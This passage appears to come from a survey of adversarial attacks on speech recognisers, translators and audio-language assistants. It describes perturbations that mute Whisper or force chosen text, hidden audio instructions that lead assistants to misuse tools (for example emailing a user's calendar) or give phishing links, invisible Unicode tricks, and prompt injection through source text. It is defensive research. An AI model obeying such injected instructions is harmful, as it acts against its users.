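Raina and colleagues made one sound to mute each of eight versions of Whisper, from tiny to medium. Each sound lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples) and resembles static, with its samples capped at 0.02 on a scale where the maximum is 1. The sounds muted Whisper completely on 97.8% to 99.7% of 2,939 new recordings, depending on the version, while a random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium multilingual version, the recordings that were not completely muted normally produced 43 words on average, and the attack cut this to 25, mainly by deleting words.

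The sounds also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings, with success rates of at least 92%. They worked less reliably when Whisper was translating:

| Version | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

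Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack works less well for languages further from English. The results for the two larger versions don't fit this, since Korean was the easiest language to mute for the small version and French was the hardest for the medium one.

A sound made to mute one size of Whisper never muted another. Raina and colleagues' explanation is that different models associate "zoo" with similar sounds because people say it, but nobody pronounces an end token, so each model associates it with a different sound. They checked this by comparing each token's position relative to ordinary words in the models' embeddings. The end token usually varied more between models than ordinary words did. But between the multilingual tiny and small versions it varied less than the average word, and the attack still didn't transfer, so the explanation is incomplete.

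Training one sound on several models at once helped only partly. A sound trained on four English-only models muted the tiny model for 95.1% of recordings and the medium model for 98.3%, but had no effect on the other two. An attacker therefore has to know which model the victim uses, or try several sounds.

Someone could use the attack to hide hate speech from automatic moderation or to stop an eavesdropper from transcribing a private recording. Raina and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the sound because it is short and has less power than speech, but did not test this with listeners.

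### Making Whisper translate instead of transcribing

In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used the same kind of prefix to override the task token. They first had Whisper medium translate French recordings into English. They then searched for a sound that made those English translations as probable as possible while the task token was still set to "transcribe".

| Length | Cap on samples | Output in English | BLEU |
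|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, set to transcribe | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| No attack, set to translate | – | 100% | 17.4 |

The strongest version of the attack made Whisper translate almost as well as it does when asked to. The BLEU scores were about the same, but on COMET, another automatic measure of translation quality, the attack scored 47.4, compared with 51.0 for a normal translation request. On the usual scale, where no sample can exceed 1, the attack's amplitude cap of 2.0 permits any sound, so the near-perfect result may require five seconds of loud noise. With the limits from *Muting Whisper*, the attack worked on fewer than half of the recordings.

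The attack either worked completely or failed completely on each recording. Stronger sounds caused more recordings to come out in English, but did not produce half-translated sentences, probably because once Whisper has started in English, it is much more likely to continue in English.

The strongest attack also produced English for more than 95% of German, Russian and Korean speech, though the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. For German, the BLEU score was 13.0 instead of 18.9. For Russian speech, 167 of the translations began with "however, it is clear", compared with one normally. Whisper apparently processed the prefix as spoken words and translated them too.

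### Later work on prefixes

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, repeated the muting attack on the English-only tiny and small versions. With the cap lowered to 0.005, a quarter of the original, the sound still muted 80.4% of recordings for the tiny version and 94.8% for the small one. Again, the sound did not transfer between versions, and it worked best at the very start of the recording. Wong and Shen ran most of their tests only once and on a small set of recordings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

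Attacks that only cause errors can transfer between sizes of Whisper. The one in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* did, giving Whisper large a word error rate of 52.96%. Muting is less likely to transfer to another model, possibly because it requires one particular token.

*GhostPrefix*, from October 2026, extends the idea to 13 open models, including CTC recognizers and language models that take sound as input. Its prefixes last about a second and imitate everyday noises such as notification tones and car horns. One kind, which makes the recognizer write a phrase of the attacker's choice before the speaker's real words, succeeded 97.6% of the time on average. Another, which replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence, succeeded 93.4% of the time. When the researchers played the prefixes through a loudspeaker, the rates were 91.5% and 89.5%.

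These rates are much higher than those of most earlier over-the-air attacks, and so far only the team that developed the method has reported them. The team calls the attack synchronization-free because the attacker doesn't have to line the sound up with particular words. However, the prefix must come first in the audio the recognizer processes, which may be difficult if the attacker can't tell when the device starts listening.

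### Forcing a chosen translation

The prefixes for Whisper change the task or the length of the output, but Liu and colleagues wanted to control the content of a translation. They had full access to Canary and four versions of Seamless, and tried to make these models translate ordinary speech into insults such as "Shame on you" and "Are you insane?" They describe their study as the first on attacks against speech translation, although Raina and colleagues had already muted Whisper while it was translating.

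Their method starts from teacher forcing, a standard way of training a decoder. For a target sentence with tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, and a sound X, the loss is

−Σₘ ln p(zₘ | X, z₁, …, zₘ₋₁)

Each token's score assumes that the earlier tokens are correct. Suppose the target is "Are you insane", and the decoder gives "Are" a probability of 0.2, "you" 0.9 after "Are", and "insane" 0.1 after "Are you". The loss is 1.61 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 4.02, which is the negative natural log of the whole sentence's probability, 0.018. The attacker can work on "insane" from the start, even while the model gets the first word wrong.

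Liu and colleagues say they use teacher forcing, but their formula and algorithm use the tokens the model has produced. If the model's first word is "The", they score "you" as a continuation of "The". The two calculations give the same loss once the model produces the whole target, so the difference affects how the search proceeds but not what counts as reaching the target.

They sum this loss over several output languages, so that one perturbation has to produce the same insult in, for example, English, Mandarin and German. This is meant to shift the model's internal representation towards the insult's meaning, which should then carry over to languages the attacker didn't include. The results for Seamless Large support this. Each cell gives the number of successes in 60 attempts, and bold marks the languages the attack optimised for.

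| Optimised for | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **52** | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | **58** | **59** | 37 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| English, Mandarin, German | **58** | **56** | **58** | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | **58** | **57** | **56** | **57** | 53 | 55 |

With four languages, the attack worked almost as well in Italian and Spanish as in the languages it was optimised for. The language of the original speech made little difference.

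An attack counts as a success here if its output is similar enough to the target sentence, even if the wording differs. To set the threshold for each target, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write six paraphrases and used the similarity score of the one least similar to the target. This is reasonable for translation, where "You should be ashamed" is as good as "Shame on you", but the success counts don't always follow the average similarity scores. When the attack optimised only for English, the German outputs were on average slightly less similar to the target than the Italian ones, yet nearly twice as many counted as successes. The lower counts in the table are therefore approximate.

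An attack can force the model to output some wordings more easily than others. To find easier wordings, the researchers had Seamless translate each target repeatedly between several languages and chose the English wording that came up most often. This changed "Are you insane?" to "Are you crazy?" and left two of the five targets unchanged. The new wordings made the attack more effective, especially in languages it hadn't been optimised for.

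The method also restricts the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, the range Yakura and Sakuma used, to avoid very low and very high sounds. It separately caps the perturbation's strength. The table shows how many of 60 attempts succeeded at each cap when the attack optimised for English and the model translated into English.

| Model | Cap 0.5 | Cap 0.1 | Cap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
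| Seamless Large | 59 | 52 | 32 |
| Seamless Medium | 60 | 57 | 44 |
| Seamless M4Tv2 | 57 | 54 | 25 |
| Seamless Expressive | 55 | 49 | 36 |

Canary was harder to attack with English alone, and only 4 of 10 attempts succeeded at a cap of 0.1. Optimising for all four languages it supports raised this to 10 of 10, so the extra languages helped even when the attacker only wanted English.

At the default cap of 0.1, measurements by Liu and colleagues don't support their claim that the perturbations are imperceptible. The altered speech scored only 1.41 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5. Random noise of the same strength scored 1.45. At a cap of 0.01 the altered speech scored 2.37, but the attack succeeded much less often. Twenty people also rated the recordings and preferred the adversarial perturbations to random noise. The researchers conclude that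 most of the perturbations at the default cap didn't significantly affect how people perceived the content, which means listeners could still follow the speech but may have noticed the noise.

### Music that translates as a sentence

The second attack uses music instead of recorded speech. Liu and colleagues noticed that the translators turn pure music into sentences, and used a music generator to control which sentence they produce. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until music remains. A text description, chords and a beat guide this process.

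The attacker runs the generator, passes the music to the translator, and calculates how far the translation is from the target. They then pass the gradient back through both networks and use it to adjust the starting noise and the parts of the generator that process the chords and beat. There is no original song to match, so the method needs no cap on loudness. A penalty keeps the starting noise close to its original form. The translator's outputs tend to have low confidence on music, so the loss also rewards high scores on the target tokens.

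The researchers tried ten target sentences on Seamless Large. When they optimised for one language at a time, between 6 (Italian) and 10 (Mandarin) succeeded. When they optimised for English, Mandarin, German and French together, the music also worked for 9 of the 10 sentences in Italian and all 10 in Spanish, though they had not optimised for either language. Canary produced 7 of the 10 English targets when they optimised for English alone, and all 10 when they optimised for its four languages. Techno, classical and orchestral music all worked.

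For the over-the-air version, they used expectation over transformation, adding echoes, background speech and random noise during the optimisation. They played the music in a small room, with a microphone or a phone half a metre from the loudspeaker. Averaged over languages and recording devices, the attack succeeded in 53% of trials on Seamless Large and 59% on Canary. Rates for individual languages ranged from 42% for Spanish on Seamless to 78% for French on Canary. Each rate comes from 60 trials but only six pieces of music, so one unusually effective or ineffective piece could change it considerably.

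Liu and colleagues warn that someone could use such music to insert insults into a live conference translation. They report no test with someone speaking over the music, and a speaker close to the microphone might drown it out. People gave the music good ratings in a listening test, but the scale measured only how unpleasant it was. That measure may be enough for this attack, since people can hear the music but have no reason to suspect that a translator will produce words from it.

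## Hidden instructions to voice assistants built on large audio-language models

A large audio-language model takes sound directly as input and answers in text or speech. Assistants built on these models can summarize meetings, identify music and hold conversations, and some can also search the web, download files and send email. An attacker who alters a recording may therefore be able to make an assistant do something the user never asked for, such as emailing the user's calendar to a stranger.

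### Sound as both data and instruction

A user can speak a request and also play a recording for the assistant to work on. Both reach the model as sound, and the model has to distinguish the request from the recording. An older voice assistant produces a transcript that other software could check before acting on it, but a model that goes straight from sound to an answer produces no transcript to check.

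These assistants use a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and its settings. The software around the model then carries out the call. An attacker who controls what the model writes therefore also controls the tools, unless the software asks the user to confirm.

In most of the attacks below, the victim is the user and the attacker is someone else who supplied or altered the sound. These attacks differ from audio jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and uses sound to get answers that the developer trained the model to refuse.

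### The first demonstrations

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes the first attack to hide instructions to an audio-language model in sound. The target was PandaGPT, an open model that accepts images and sound as well as text. The attacker sends the victim an audio clip carrying the hidden instructions, and the victim asks the model to describe it, so the attack can work even if the model has no internet connection.

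Two simpler approaches did not work. Mixing a spoken instruction into the clip had no effect on PandaGPT. The researchers also considered making the clip's internal representation match that of a written instruction, but separate networks encode sound and text, and they produce representations that are too different. PandaGPT also reduces a whole clip to a list of numbers the size of a single text token's representation, which leaves little room for a sentence.

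Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead used gradients to alter the clip until the model's first answer was text they had chosen. In one example, the model was asked to describe the sound and answered with a phishing message. In another, its first answer included a statement that it would follow an instruction to mention Italy. A chatbot receives the whole conversation with each new request, including its own answers, so this statement was part of the input for the second answer, which did mention Italy.

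PandaGPT could still answer questions about what was in the clip, but the user could read the instruction in the first answer. The researchers did not limit the size of the perturbation or try to hide it. They give a few example conversations but no success rates.

### From a chosen answer to an action

Three years later, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the *Devil's Whisper* team, tested a much more developed version called AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. In AudioHijack, the attacker is a third party who controls only the audio data, such as someone who publishes a video, takes part in an online meeting, or puts a sound file where an automated agent will fetch it. The attacker knows the model's parameters but can't hear or change the user's request.

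The attacker chooses a target response and optimises the recording until the model produces it. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of target response: claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing to help, stating a falsehood, giving the user a link to a scam site, adopting a persona, and misusing a tool.

The perturbation makes the model write the start of an answer, and the model then continues in the same direction. The name "hidden instruction" is therefore slightly misleading, because the recording doesn't contain a sentence that the model reads and follows. If the target response is a statement that the model will talk like a pirate, the attack succeeds only if the model then keeps doing so. If the target is a complete tool call, the surrounding software carries it out, so the model doesn't have to obey anything.

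### Gradients through audio tokens

Some models turn sound into discrete audio tokens, which blocks the usual gradient calculation. An encoder converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, and the model replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If the list had only one number and the codebook had the entries 0 and 1, both 0.30 and 0.31 would become 0. The small change has no effect on the model's answer, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to alter the sound.

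AudioHijack calculates the gradient as if the model used a mixture of all the entries, with more weight on the nearer ones. If each weight is proportional to e^(−distance), entry 0 has a weight of 59.9% at 0.30 and 59.4% at 0.31. From this change, the attacker can tell that raising the value moves the sound towards entry 1. The method also adds random noise to the choice, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax sampling. When calculating the model's answer, it still picks a single entry, as the real model would.

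### Working with requests the attacker hasn't heard

A perturbation optimised for one request often fails with another. Chen and colleagues therefore minimised the average loss over 100 typed and spoken requests, much as over-the-air attackers average across many rooms. They then tested each recording on 100 other requests.

They also tried to draw the model's attention to the recording. To write each token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and these weights add up to 1. In failed attacks, more of the weight went to the user's request and less to the altered audio. Let W be the total weight on the audio tokens, averaged over the parts of the network and the tokens of the target response. AudioHijack adds the loss

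max(0.015 − W, 0)

and multiplies it by 50. If W is 0.010, this adds 0.25 to the total loss. Once W reaches 0.015, it adds nothing.

The researchers tested both techniques on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings optimised for one request caused the intended misbehaviour with new requests in 18% to 65% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings optimised for many requests did so in more than 77%. The attention loss raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for single-request recordings and by 1 to 14 for many-request recordings, so it helped most when the attacker had few requests to train on.

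### A perturbation that sounds like an echo

Most earlier attacks add a perturbation that can sound like electronic noise to the carrier. AudioHijack changes the carrier's echo instead. It divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with its own short filter. Each filter starts as the impulse response of a real room, which the optimisation then adjusts. A penalty keeps the result close to what the carrier would sound like in that room, and a final step restores the original loudness.

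People can hear the recording and its echo, although press reports have called these sounds inaudible. The echo is meant to sound like that of an ordinary room. For speech, Chen and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.3 dB and a score of 3.16 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality. The better of two methods that add a perturbation got 22.2 dB and 2.23.

However, they compared AudioHijack's recordings with a carrier that already had the room's echo, and the other methods' recordings with the clean carrier. The 29.3 dB therefore measures only how far the sound differs from the carrier with an ordinary echo. If they had used the clean carrier for AudioHijack too, the echo would have counted as part of the perturbation and the ratio would have been lower.

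The study involved no human subjects, so the claim that the attack is imperceptible rests only on automatic measures. The researchers supplied the recordings as files instead of playing them through a loudspeaker, and they leave tests on phones and smart speakers to future work. A real room would add a second echo to the artificial one, and it is unknown whether the attack would still work.

### Results on 13 open models

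Chen and colleagues tried to make each of 13 models give ten target responses that didn't involve tools. They tested each combination on 100 new requests, for a total of 13,000 trials. The trials are not independent, because they used only 130 altered recordings, one for each model and response.

The exact target response appeared in an average of 89% to 95% of trials across the models, depending on the misbehaviour. Three language models judged that the answer as a whole showed the intended misbehaviour in 84% to 94% of trials. The second figure matters more because VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the attacker's falsehood and then corrected it.

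SpeechGPT was the exception, with the target response appearing in only 23% to 57% of its trials and the misbehaviour following in 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small set of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker few ways to make fine adjustments. The two other models that rely entirely on audio tokens have more than 16,300 each, and the attack worked well on both. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't vary the number of tokens within one model.

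Three of the models can use tools, and the researchers gave them ones for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. The attack aimed to make the model output either a complete tool call or a sentence agreeing to the task, in which case the model then had to write the call itself. The table shows how often the models made the right call with the right settings.

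| Task | Form of the target | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| List the calendar, then email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The last task requires two calls, and the attacker can't write the second in advance because it depends on what is in the calendar. Voxtral-Mini's rate is lower because it tends to ask the user to confirm before it sends the email. This is a modest obstacle, but it gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

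The attack worked less often in longer recordings. The researchers altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, reply that it couldn't hear the audio. This worked in 97% of trials with a one-minute clip and 58% with a ten-minute clip, where the altered part was 2.5% of the recording. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. They didn't test a harder goal, such as a tool call, in long recordings.

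### Models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial models, one hosted on Microsoft Azure and two hosted by Mistral. For each misbehaviour they used 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
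| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two columns show attacks on hosted versions of models that anyone can download, so the attacker had a nearly exact copy to practise on. Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer because the researchers attacked it with recordings made for Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different and much smaller language model. Phishing links transferred worst, probably because the model has to reproduce a link exactly, while it can refuse a request in many different words.

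The percentages would be lower for recordings that hadn't been tested first, since all of these recordings had already worked locally. The researchers supplied the tool definitions themselves, through the companies' programming interfaces. The results show that the hosted models will write harmful tool calls, but not that anyone took over a finished product with access to a customer's email.

Chen and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure and gave them example attacks. Their paper doesn't mention a reply from either company or a change to any product.

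### Attempts to block or detect AudioHijack

The same study tested several countermeasures, most of them adapted from defences against injection through text. The simplest was a warning in the prompt, with one example of a normal exchange and one of an attack. It lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours, but helped more against refusals and phishing links.

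The researchers also had the model check whether its own answer matched the user's request. This caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. It worked better for openly malicious answers than for refusals or claims that the audio was empty, since either could be an honest response.

Other detectors altered the input and checked whether the model's output probabilities changed sharply, since a perturbation often stops working when the input is disturbed. A detector that hid some of the audio tokens had an equal error rate between 21% and 36%, meaning that it missed that share of attacks and raised false alarms on the same share of harmless inputs. Detectors that distorted the sound itself, for example by filtering or resampling, did little better than guessing.

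The most successful detector compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request throughout the network, and learned to distinguish normal patterns from those caused by an attack. Its precision was 98% and its recall 93%.

Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and lowered the attention target from 0.015 to 0.010, which made the pattern less unusual. The detector caught 69% of these attacks, down from 93%, and its precision fell to 90%. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

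Even the original 98% precision could mean many false alarms in practice. If half the recordings in the test were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the normal ones. In a service where one recording in 1,000 is an attack, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every attack caught. Running the detector also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model would depend on the supplier to run it.

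### Attacking only the encoder

AudioHijack requires the parameters of the whole model, but many companies combine a freely available audio encoder with a language model they keep secret. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) showed that the encoder's parameters can be enough for an attack.

They synthesised a spoken command and ran it through the encoder, which produced a sequence of vectors B₁ to B_L. They then looked for one perturbation that, when added to any recording, makes the encoder produce nearly the same sequence. If A₁ to A_L are the vectors for the altered recording, the loss is

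(1/L) · Σₜ (1 − cosine similarity of Aₜ and Bₜ)

It is zero when every pair of vectors points in the same direction. The language model then receives almost the same input as if someone had spoken the command. This avoids the problem that stopped Bagdasaryan and colleagues from matching representations, because both the altered recording and the target are sounds.

Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder is a version of Whisper's. They used audiobook recordings to train a separate universal perturbation for each of three commands, then tested each one on 1,000 new recordings from each of three collections.

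| Command | Customer requests in three accents | Audiobooks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |

Random noise with the same cap on its samples never worked. Leaving out the language model also made each optimisation step 3.7 times as fast and halved the memory required.

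An attack counted as successful if the model's transcript matched the command, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For "Hey Qwen", the researchers also accepted common spellings of the name. The experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would have acted on a command, for example by unlocking a door. Ziv and colleagues argue that the attack threatens closed models that use an open encoder, but they tested only one model, which is open. If a company has trained its copy of the encoder further, a perturbation made for the public version may not work. They also call the perturbation subtle but don't report a listening test.

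### Surviving compression

Messaging apps, phone services and streaming sites compress sound before a model receives it, which often removes the perturbation. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) used a neural audio codec, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound, to create perturbations that survive this compression.

CodecAttack converts the carrier into the neural codec's internal representation, perturbs that representation, and converts the result back into a sound file. The network that reconstructs the sound produces hardly any energy above 4,000 Hz, so the perturbation is mostly at lower frequencies, which compression formats preserve best. During optimisation, the attack also compresses the sound at a randomly chosen quality with Opus, a format common in calls and voice messages.

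For comparison, they perturbed the waveform directly, with the same training and about the same signal-to-noise ratio. Both attacks were meant to make Qwen2-Audio, acting as a bank's telephone agent, produce a sentence such as a transfer confirmation. The table shows the success rates after compression to 128 kilobits per second.

| Format | CodecAttack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 88% | 26% |
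| MP3 | 88% | 24% |
| AAC | 2% | 0% |

The attack was trained without MP3 or AAC, so its success on MP3 suggests that it doesn't depend on one format. AAC compression stopped the attack on speech, but on music it still succeeded in 85% of cases when the same model judged whether a piece was made by AI, and in 89% when the model judged whether a piece infringed copyright. Stronger compression also reduced the attack's success, which fell to 10% in the bank test with Opus at 16 kilobits per second.

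The drawback is a much louder perturbation. In the bank test the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, so the speech had less than four times the perturbation's energy. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that people can hear it. This may not matter when the attacker is calling a bank's automated agent, because there may be no one else on the line to notice.

CodecAttack still requires the target model's parameters, and recordings made for one model didn't work on the two others. Roh and colleagues tested only audio files, without playing them through a loudspeaker. The encoder-only attack by Ziv and colleagues alters only the recording and uses the encoder to calculate the changes. Roh and colleagues misread it as changing the victim model's internal values while it runs, and conclude that it would survive compression automatically. Whether the perturbation survives compression is untested.

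### Speaking over the user

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the model. While the user is talking to the assistant, the attacker plays a spoken command disguised by means such as ultrasound, noise-like distortion, very fast speech, dialect or a foreign language. The attacker boosts the command and shortens it to fit the time the assistant is listening. The command begins with words that present it as an update to the current task, and the model follows it as an instruction.

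The researchers tested 11 assistants in a simulated environment that recorded which tools each one tried to use. On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time on average across ten methods. These methods differ greatly in how noticeable they are, and a bystander would hear many of them as noise or speech. The attacker gives up much of the concealment that AudioHijack is designed to provide, but can target a closed model directly.

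Liu and colleagues also tested some of the attacks with volunteers and a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. The volunteers found some of the commands hard to notice or understand. The researchers say that their evidence from physical tests is limited to particular cases and that they reported their findings to the vendors concerned.

One proposed defence separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the commands come from the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks without needing a sample of the user's voice, but raised more false alarms when several people were talking.

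## Written instructions that language models obey and users do not notice

An attacker can also hide instructions in text. The user may see a normal sentence on screen while the model receives different characters, or may ask the model to translate a passage they can't read. With a voice assistant, the user may hear only part of what the model writes.

### Different characters behind the same sentence

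The attacks on translators described earlier replace letters or words, so anyone who reads the source sentence can see the changes. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, found changes that don't appear on the screen. Computers store each character as a number, and the Unicode standard assigns one to each of more than 140,000 characters. Some characters look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter "a". Others have no visible shape and only control how a program displays the text around them.

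| Change | What the reader sees | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | The same word | A rare token, or one that stands for anything unknown |
| Invisible character | Nothing extra | An unknown token, or a word broken into pieces |
| Reordering mark | Characters in the expected order | The same characters in a different order |
| Deletion character | Text without the deleted characters | The deleted characters as well |

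Reordering marks exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and a document may mix them with English.

In one example, a translation model correctly translated "And I think about my father" into French. Inserting an invisible character into "about" changed the French to a sentence about the end of the road for the father, probably because the model processed "bout", French for "end", as a separate word. With two characters, one of which split "father" into "fat" and "her", the French expressed worry about body fat. The BLEU score fell from 100 to 19.3 with one character and 12.4 with two. With five, it was 0.9, and most of the output was one word repeated.

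The black-box attack tries random placements, keeps those that change the translation most, and combines them over up to ten rounds. Boucher and colleagues tested it on an English-to-French transformer with 500 sentences, and it took about seven minutes per sentence. Across the translators and text classifiers they tested, they report that one change could significantly reduce performance and three could make most models practically useless. They also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's translator with 20 sentences, and sentences made for one service also damaged the other's translations. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes separate work, called ZeW, in which zero-width characters made Google Translate give wrong results.

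These translation tests measured only damage, but reordering marks can also give an attacker control over the content. In one example, an English instruction to send money to account 1234 appears on the screen, but the stored digits are 4321, so the French translation gives the account as 4321. A better model wouldn't help, because the translator correctly translated the stored text. The attacker also doesn't need to search for a perturbation.

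Someone could also use these changes to hide a message from moderators. Boucher and colleagues imagine a government inciting violence in a language that a social media company's staff don't speak. The government's supporters would read the posts normally, but the moderators' translations would be useless. Deletion characters are less practical for this, because text copied from a screen usually doesn't include the deleted characters.

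### What the vendors changed

A developer can remove invisible characters before translation, though Persian and some other languages use a few of them legitimately. Boucher and colleagues also tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with text recognition software. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alike letters. But it lowered the BLEU score on normal text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it.

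The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies and suggested defences. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) reports that more than two years later, the companies had changed almost nothing. The exception was Google Translate, which appeared to resist look-alike letters and invisible characters but was still vulnerable to reordering marks. Boucher submitted this thesis in December 2023, and there appears to be no later published test of the same services.

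Boucher also disclosed a similar attack on program source code, which led to patches for dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories. He suggests that companies are slower to fix language models because retraining is expensive and because security and machine learning teams each expect the other to act. The way he reported the problems may also have mattered. He reported the source code attack through bug bounty programs and a national coordination centre, but only wrote to contacts at the companies about the language models.

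Some systems still don't convert look-alike letters to ordinary ones. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes, or about 60 per text, reduced a text detector's detection rate from 100% to 59%. The detector uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current translators.

### Meaningless strings that steer a model

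A universal trigger is a short string that pushes a model towards a particular output when added to almost any input. The reader can see the string but can't tell what it will make the model do. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found such strings with gradient-guided token replacement, the method that Wallace's later study used against machine translation systems.

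The researchers tested triggers on three kinds of model. The first decides whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does, a trigger reduced the model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The second answers questions about a passage, and a trigger made it give the same violent phrase in reply to 72% of "why" questions. The third was GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model, and a trigger made it continue harmless text with racist remarks. The researchers needed access to a model's parameters to find a trigger, but the triggers also worked on other models in all three tasks.

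A trigger works through associations the model learned in training, not through an instruction in the ordinary sense, and many triggers look like random words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can detect such ungrammatical strings, and tries to produce natural-sounding ones. Later researchers extended the search to strings that make chat models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

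### Translators that answer the text

A general language model can translate when given an instruction to do so, followed by the source text. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection through the source text.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether models asked to translate a text would obey instructions inside it. Before each of 817 factual questions, they added a sentence telling the model to answer the question and not translate it. They tested six families of models, ranging from 61 million to 175 billion parameters, on translation between English and German, French, Romanian or Russian, though they did not test every model in every direction.

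BLEU was unsuitable for detecting when a model answered a question instead of translating it, because an answer can share more words with the reference translation than a correct translation does. In one example, the translation scored 23 and the answer 39. The study therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark. This measure is crude, since a model also passes if it copies the English question untranslated, as some versions of Llama 2 did.

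Larger models were sometimes easier to divert. When OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translated from English into German or French, the mid-sized ones were the most resistant and the largest were much less so, but two later OpenAI models of the same size as the largest reversed this trend. Llama 2 also became more vulnerable with size when translating into English with no example in the prompt, but including a single example translation prevented this. Training and prompt format can therefore matter as much as size.

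The table shows the average share of outputs that ended with a question mark.

| Direction | Ordinary questions | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that models are more easily distracted by text in English, which dominates their training data. The table only partly supports this, because models did worse with English questions even without an attack, and the added instruction lowered the share by similar amounts in both directions, about 25 to 28 percentage points for German and 19 for French. The averages for the two directions also cover different models, because the researchers tested the T5 and FLAN-T5 families only on translation from English.

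*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) describes a larger test by the same two researchers, who ran it on the systems in a 2024 translation competition. They compared the direct instruction with four other formats. In the "task switch" format, the source text looks like a finished translation followed by a new task, so that the developer's instruction seems to apply only to the first part. Another format adds an example question and answer, and the last two put the same material into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

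They used a version of GPT-4 to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the share classified as answers.

| Format | General language models | Language models tuned for translation | Other competition entries | Commercial online translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Direct instruction | 46% | 26% | 22% | 14% |
| Task switch | 39% | 31% | 30% | 32% |
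| Task switch with example | 36% | 27% | 23% | 28% |
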